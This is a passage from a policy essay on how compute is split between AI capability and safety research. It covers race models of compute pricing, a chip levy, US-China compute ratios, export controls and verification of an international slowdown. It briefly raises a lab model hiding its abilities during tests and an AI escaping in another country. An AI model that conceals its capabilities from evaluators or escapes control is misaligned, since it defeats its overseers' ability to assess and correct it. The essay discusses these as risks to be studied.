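The consortium is a good precedent for public machines but a weaker one for frontier labs. Most of the computers already ran scientific work for outside users, so their owners mainly changed the order of the queue. Members volunteered, and none fell behind a competitor by helping. A frontier lab that lent half its chips to safety researchers would lose customers or delay its next model. In 2021 a US government report proposed a permanent version, a National Strategic Computing Reserve, whose members would agree in advance what to contribute and who could use it. An AI safety reserve would need similar agreements and a list of experiments worth running.

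### Why cheaper compute may not make developers safer

Governments can also influence labs by changing what they pay for compute. Making compute cheaper might reduce safety, even though each lab could afford more safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model of a race to explain why. Each company divides its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes it less likely to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

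In the model, performance p and safety s are

p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that a company does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance improves.

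Suppose that two identical companies each have 9 to 1 odds of not causing a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Suppose also that α and β are both one half. Compute then becomes so cheap that each company buys four times as much for both performance and safety. Performance doubles, and the extra safety research alone would double the odds. But if θ = 2, doubling performance also divides the odds by four, so they fall to 4.5 to 1 and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 67 percent. If θ = 0.5, the odds rise to about 12.7 to 1 and the chance rises to 86 percent.

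The example fixes how each company divides its compute. Jensen and colleagues let companies choose the split and found the same threshold when the companies are identical. More expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θβ is greater than α, and less likely if it is smaller. A tax on compute therefore improves safety only if gains in performance outpace gains in safety research. Many people who worry about advanced AI believe that they do, but this is hard to confirm. Jensen and colleagues note that there is much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does.

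Subsidising a single company's compute can raise the overall risk of disaster, even if that company spends some of the compute on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival companies each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. A government gives one of them cheap compute, and it uses enough of that compute for safety to raise its chance to 92 percent. The other, afraid of falling behind, moves compute from safety to performance, and its chance drops to 85 percent. The chance that neither causes a disaster falls from 81 to 78 percent.

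In the model, a very large subsidy solves this problem. Once the rival can no longer compete, the favoured company has no reason to hurry and can spend its subsidised compute on safety. However, this result assumes that companies want performance only to win. Real labs earn more from a better model even without a close rival, so a heavily subsidised lab might keep putting performance first. The subsidy would also be very expensive. If OpenAI alone spends $50 billion a year on compute, stopping its rivals from competing could cost tens of billions.

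If two companies differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, Jensen and colleagues often get a better result by subsidising the less careful one, because it would cut more corners to catch up. Helping the careful company is reliably better if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost trivially easy. These findings are patterns that appear when the model is solved for many combinations of numbers, and they have not been proved to hold in general.

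Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Attaching conditions is probably much better, for example by giving a discount to companies that pass a safety audit.

The condition would have to cover more than the lab's use of the subsidised chips. Suppose a lab uses 36,000 chips for safety research and a government lends it another 10,000 for the same purpose. The lab can move 10,000 of its own chips to capability research and still have 36,000 working on safety. It has met the condition on the borrowed chips, but the government has in effect subsidised capability research. A discount that applied only to safety compute above the previous year's share would prevent this, although it would need the kind of audited log that Dean and Larsen propose. A grant to a group that does only safety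 research avoids the problem, because the group has no capability programme to expand.

### A tax on AI chips

In 2025 the economist Charles Jones asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. He had calculated that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe would be justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even without counting benefits to future generations.

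A small levy would raise far more than donors give. Spending on AI chips and data centres, including buildings and power equipment, was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so a 1 percent levy would raise about $10 billion. If chips account for half of that spending, a 1 percent levy on chips alone would raise about $5 billion, which is 100 times NVIDIA's annual gift. Both amounts are well short of Jones's figure of 1 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at about 3 percent of US GDP, so Jones's figure is roughly $330 billion, and raising that much would require a levy of about a third on all AI investment.

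At 1 percent, the levy would hardly slow anyone down. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so two weeks of progress would offset the price increase. The value of θ therefore matters little here. The case for a small levy depends on what the government does with the revenue.

The levy has some practical advantages over a minimum safety share. Tax officials would need sales records and would not have to judge which of a lab's experiments count as safety research. Revenue would grow with the industry, unlike a fixed gift. It would also reach the companies outside the five best-supplied labs, which hold more than half of the world's AI compute. Some of them could fairly object that a hospital's image-reading model has little to do with the danger. A government could instead tax only the largest developers, but 1 percent of OpenAI's planned compute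 spending is just $500 million. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so Congress could not simply tax every chip that American companies sell.

If chip makers could not increase production quickly, the revenue would only redirect existing compute. Supply was tight in 2026, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent. A safety fund that spent $10 billion in this market would outbid other users, and the first to lose access to chips might be small companies or universities rather than frontier labs. Over several years, higher demand should lead manufacturers to build more chips.

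Safety researchers also could not use $10 billion a year at present. Giving £1 million to each of the 800 applicants to the Alignment Project would have cost about $1.1 billion, a ninth of the levy's revenue. At the same rate, funding the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost only £41 million. Reviewers may have had good reasons to turn some of them down, but a modest increase in public funding could probably support worthwhile research now. Spending billions would require more trained researchers, or AI systems that can do much of their work and produce results that people can trust.

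### What outsiders still cannot study

When OpenAI announced its grant, it acknowledged that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of compute. More chips would solve only the lack of compute. Suppose a university group wants to know whether a lab's newest model hides its abilities during tests. The group could run a million copies of an open-weight model and still not find out, because the answer depends on how the lab trained its own model.

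Researchers can pay to use the companies' released models, but they usually see only the answers. For an open-weight model, an outside group can build detectors like those in OpenAI's new monitoring, but it cannot check whether they work on Astra. Open-weight models also lag some months behind closed ones, so the group may be studying behaviour that the labs have moved past. The lab also has evidence that outsiders cannot buy, such as its training data, copies of a model saved partway through training, and records of what its agents did at work.

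Government testers have better access to unreleased models. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reports that the AI Security Institute will test some models before their release with developers such as OpenAI. A funder could try to extend that access to outside researchers by paying a lab to run their experiments on its unreleased models. The researchers would send their code, and the lab would return the results without handing over the model. The researchers would have to trust the lab to run the code faithfully, and the lab would have to accept that they might publish something embarrassing.

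Independence is also the best reason to fund people outside the labs. OpenAI argues that the field needs researchers whose ideas don't fit any one company's plans, in case today's main methods stop working as models improve. Independent research matters more if labs hand much of their safety research to copies of a single model, which share the same blind spots. A university group with a different theory and a few hundred chips could find an error that thousands of copies of a lab's model had all missed.

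## Would a safety share survive competition between countries?

A law that makes every American lab move compute from capability research to safety would not slow Chinese labs, so China may catch up if it doesn't do the same. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer he didn't know whether the US would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too.

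*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a detailed reply published by Forethought in October 2026, assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks how much it would harm US national security. Parrack thinks the US has room to slow down, because its lead over China is only a few months in AI research but several years in compute, of which it has about nine times as much. Hurrying may also gain little time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

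### How large the lead is

Estimating such a ratio requires assigning each of the world's AI chips to a country. Parrack's nine is near the top of the published range. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the US 75 percent of the world's AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, a ratio of 5. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives 77 and 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* put the ratio at roughly seven in November 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at ten a year earlier.

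The estimates don't all count the same thing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the chips installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Suppose the US has 75 units of compute, China has 10 and other countries have 15, of which Chinese firms rent 3 and American firms use 10. The US-to-China ratio is then 7.5 by location, 5.8 by Rhodium's method and 6.5 by who uses the chips.

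A national total is also a poor guide to any one lab's compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so Parrack's estimate implies roughly the same diminishing returns as Gan's model.

The ratio of US to Chinese compute matters more for running AI than for developing it. With nine times China's compute, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers, including defenders against Chinese attacks. Parrack adds that if China put half of its one unit of compute into R&D and the US matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. But this counts only one American research effort. If four competing US labs each matched China's R&D, the US would have 7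 units left, or 14 times as much.

### What giving up 25 or 80 percent would leave

Suppose the US and China start by devoting the same share of their compute to capability research, and the US then gives up part of its share. The table shows how much capability compute the US would have for each unit China has.

| Advantage before the cut | Where the figure comes from | After giving up 25% | After giving up 80% |
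|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Rhodium, 2027, with strict export controls | 9 | 2.4 |
| 9 | Parrack, whole countries | 6.75 | 1.8 |
| 6 | Rhodium, before stricter controls | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | Parrack, leading labs | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Rhodium, 2030, lowest estimate | 2.25 | 0.6 |

A 25 percent cut leaves the US well ahead of China in every row. After an 80 percent cut, the US has more capability compute than China only in the first three rows. By the square-root rule, a leading American lab would do research at about 84 percent of its Chinese counterpart's speed.

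The domestic proposals would require cuts closer to the larger one. Dean and Larsen's cap would lower capability research from 64 to 15 percent of compute at their hypothetical lab. If every American lab made the same cut, a ninefold advantage would fall to 2.1 times. The AI Futures Project's two minimums would lower capability research at Gan's lab from 50 to 5 percent of compute. The same cut across American labs would reduce the ninefold advantage to 0.9 times, a slight disadvantage.

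China could also respond by moving all of its compute to capability research. If it had been using half of its compute for that, every figure in the last two columns would halve. From a starting ratio of nine, the US would then have 3.4 times China's capability compute after a 25 percent cut and 0.9 times after an 80 percent cut. China would have no compute left to serve its customers, so it probably couldn't keep this up for long.

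### If China pools its chips

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute when the US can't, export controls might fail, or the US might lose its lead by accident. Pooling is a serious worry because a frontier model comes from one project, not from a whole country. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the best American labs. According to the paper, China had enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 chips, and possibly to keep pace as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

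Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 suggest that a Chinese national project could have roughly matched OpenAI or Anthropic in R&D compute, even if the US had nine times as much compute as China. If the two countries had 90 percent of the 16 million H100 equivalents then running, a nine-to-one split gives the US about 13 million and China 1.4 million. Pooling half of China's share in a single research project would have given that project about 720,000. OpenAI had 1.7 million in all, or 850,000 for R&D if it used half for that, and Anthropic had perhaps 600,000 for R&D. With a six-to-one split, the Chinese project would have had about a million, more than either company had for R&D.

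To pool its chips, though, China would have to take them away from companies that use them for other products, and make rival labs cooperate. CSIS also expects that, if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, which would make a large national lead harder to overcome.

### If export controls fail

The US lead depends partly on keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. Blablová and Rahman write in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Rhodium projects how the gap could change by 2030 under two American policies.

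| US policy | If China's own chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent US chips through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict limits on rental, smuggling and sales | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls raise the ratio in both columns. But the US lead is no larger under strict controls with fast growth in China's chip production than under the looser policy with slow growth. A plan that relies on a nine-to-one ratio for many years therefore depends on how fast China's chip production grows as well as on US law.

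Enforcement has been weak too. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, came under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. The department restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities only in late November, after the affair became public.

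### If the US loses its lead by accident

The AI Futures Project says the US could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This would be easier if labs had only moved their chips to other work, because they could move them back, but they would still need warning that China was catching up.

Suppose the US is six months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at the original pace. The US lead shrinks by half a month every month. If it takes six months to recognise the danger, agree to act and get the labs back to full speed, the US loses three more months of its lead. To keep a lead of at least two months, it would have to start that process when the lead fell to five months, only two months into the slowdown.

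Theft would be much faster than that. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing model weights, copying secret algorithms or distilling American models, which means training its own models on the American models' answers. The table above compares how fast each country can do research, but someone who steals a finished model doesn't need to repeat the research. A ninefold advantage would then only let the US run more copies of a model both countries had.

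Slowing down could even increase the lead if labs used the time to improve their security. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab is eight months ahead and has a 50 percent chance of losing its newest model to thieves, which would erase the lead. Its expected lead is then four months. If it used two months of its lead to improve security and cut the chance of theft to 10 percent, its expected lead would be 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 months. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both make this argument, and neither thinks that American labs are close to being secure against a foreign state.

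### Whether China would slow down too

The AI Futures Project also expects an American slowdown to slow China, because China would have fewer advances to distil or steal. It estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. China now stays roughly the same distance behind, so it is moving at about the American pace. If it needed 12 months to make four to eight months' worth of progress, it would be moving at between one third and two thirds of that pace. On these estimates, copying accounts for a large part of China's speed, but not all of it.

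Chinese open-weight models are strong enough to test this claim. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and that evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had come out only five weeks earlier and had been unavailable for nearly three of those weeks, so Moonshot can't have learned much from it, though it could have learned from older models.

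*America First* concludes that Kimi K3 definitely borrows from American models, but that this doesn't explain all of its abilities. Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use. The essay still finds it very plausible that pacing American AI would slow open models elsewhere. That seems right for distillation, which depends on access to better models, but less convincing for ideas that Chinese researchers have already had or could have without help. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan put the top Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones and said that Chinese labs were short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. More money or chips could therefore make up for some of what Chinese labs could no longer copy.

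The domestic rules would also leave Chinese labs a lot to copy. US labs would have to use 70 percent of their compute for customers, so they would keep selling access to their current models. They would also have to publish their safety research, and Chinese labs could use any part of it that improved capability. The AI Futures Project recognises this, and thinks it makes more sense for the US to reveal algorithmic secrets under an international agreement than on its own.

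### What an agreement would need

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US can gain at most about a year by slowing down alone. An international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades. It would need a chip count that both countries trusted, a shared definition of what the chips may be used for, inspections, and a response to cheating.

Undercounting American chips would be more dangerous than undercounting Chinese chips by the same percentage, because the US has far more of them. If China hid a tenth of its 1.4 million H100 equivalents, it would have about 140,000 outside the agreement, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023. If the US hid a tenth, it would have 1.3 million, nearly as many as China's whole declared stock. China would therefore want a very accurate count of American chips. Both countries would also have to find chips in third countries, which the AI Futures Project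 calls "dark compute" when they are unmonitored.

The countries would then have to decide whether to set limits as shares of compute or as absolute amounts. If both put 25 percent of their compute into safety, the US keeps its ninefold advantage, and China may refuse to make that permanent. If both may use the same number of chips for capability research, the US gives up its advantage, which Congress would be unlikely to accept. A reader commenting on Forethought's critique of the AI Futures Project's plan suggested further research on how to design a deal that preserves the present balance of power.

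Even if two governments agreed on what counts as safety work, each would suspect the other of disguising capability research as safety research. Publishing everything would help, but each would still need to know that the other had left nothing out. The company logs and audits proposed for American labs may not satisfy a foreign government.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in labs and data centres, question them and examine the hardware, much as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and banks. Rivals have allowed each other similar access before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes how American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, in a joint experiment that helped later arms control agreements.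 Countries could start small, with a similar trial at one data centre each.

The AI Futures Project thinks that without such preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, because nobody could check what the chips were doing. If engineers had already worked out how to modify data centres to run models but not train them, the chips could keep serving customers.

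Cheating is dangerous because a government can quickly switch chips from safety work to capability research. Suppose both countries hold capability research at 5 percent of their compute. A government that abandoned the agreement could raise this to 50 percent almost at once, and by Gan's formula its research would go about three times as fast. It would have even more compute if the world had kept building chips in the meantime. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which both countries would lose their chips if either broke the agreement. Forethought's reader points out that nobody knows how quickly a cheater could gain a decisive advantage, and asks whether the world should also make chips more slowly.

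### Redirecting the chips or stopping them

The AI Futures Project describes its preferred agreement in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The agreement deliberately slows the discovery of better algorithms, but the world keeps building data centres, so AI improves mainly through additional chips. All AI research is public. Governments allow compute to grow because they can monitor it, and they can direct more of it to safety each year.

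The scenario also includes Plan S, a much longer halt of more than 25 years. This is closest to the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. During a halt there would be no capability research to take compute from, so a minimum safety share would have little purpose. Some supporters of a halt expect progress on alignment to come from theory that needs hardly any compute, and would prefer the world to have fewer chips. The AI Futures Project considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than its own.

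A variant of Plan A would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, though more slowly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. One supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

Critics worry that all plans based on data centres would fail if someone found a far more efficient way to build AI. If an algorithm did the same work with a tenth of the compute, China's 140,000 hidden chips could do as much as its whole stock could before. Defenders of Plan A reply that most algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, which the agreement would limit. One critic would also restrict what researchers may tell each other. That would keep a dangerous discovery from the public, but if officials from both countries worked in each other's labs, both governments would learn of it and could use it in secret.

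### Where the governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China were far from an agreement on compute. American policy aimed mostly to keep China's supply small, and it had changed direction within the year. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced in January that the bureau would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of each such product to China to half of what American customers receive.

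The government tightened the rules again on 19 November. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for its advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This closes a gap that had let Chinese developers rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. Ahmed reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

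The rule targets Chinese customers, but others can still download Chinese models and run them on American chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure is helping those models spread. Some of the AI workers counted in Parrack's ninefold advantage may therefore be Chinese models.

Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, say the US can safely slow its own labs only if China slows down too. Opponents, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, say tighter controls would make China self-sufficient sooner. Rhodium thinks the most likely course is an inconsistent mix of the two approaches. The Chinese government has been pushing its companies to buy domestic chips.

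China has acknowledged the dangers of advanced AI in international statements, including the declaration it signed with the US and others at Bletchley Park in 2023. It also has the world's most detailed AI regulations, with compulsory registration and testing of models, and these haven't dramatically slowed innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But it has not promised to use any particular share of its compute for safety.

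Even people who favour talks disagree about their purpose. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two views. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo expects the talks to produce a way of managing crises, with agreed red lines, but not arms control. Only the agreements McGuire wants could include a limit on compute, but a crisis channel might still help if a monitor in one country detected an escaped AI in the other.

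### Countries with few chips, and the power of those with many

Countries other than the US and China had about 10 percent of the world's AI chips in 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. If they still had that share at the end of 2025, they had 1.6 million H100 equivalents, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone. They have little influence on the pace of AI, but few of them have a frontier lab that could fall behind, so the competition argument hardly applies to them. If they put just over 2 percent of their chips into safety research, they would match the 36,000 H100 equivalents that Anthropic seems to use for it.

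However, their access to new chips depends largely on the US government. Fedasiuk describes the US as the world's supplier of advanced compute and wants it to sell to everyone except China (*AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, 2026). The November rule nonetheless added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there might end up in China. It exempts qualifying users with headquarters in the US, so building a data centre in Malaysia may be easier for an American company than for a Malaysian one.

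That is a small example of a larger worry that whoever controls compute for the sake of safety gains power over everyone else. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the idea of compute governance. Anthropic argues that China is most likely to engage on safety if the US has a secure lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to such an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the US would still control the AI.

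A country that devotes a large share of its compute to safety could still alarm its rivals, because the chips can return to other work. If the US has nine units of compute and China has one, a quarter of American compute is 2.25 units, more than twice everything China has. Chinese planners would have to consider that an American safety programme of that size could become a weapons programme within days. There is a similar danger inside a country if one agency or company controls the safety compute. Publishing the research wouldn't solve this, because whoever controls the chips could still reassign them. Several countries could instead run part of the safety compute jointly, in places where no single government could reassign it without the others noticing. This would also give countries with few chips a say in how it is used.
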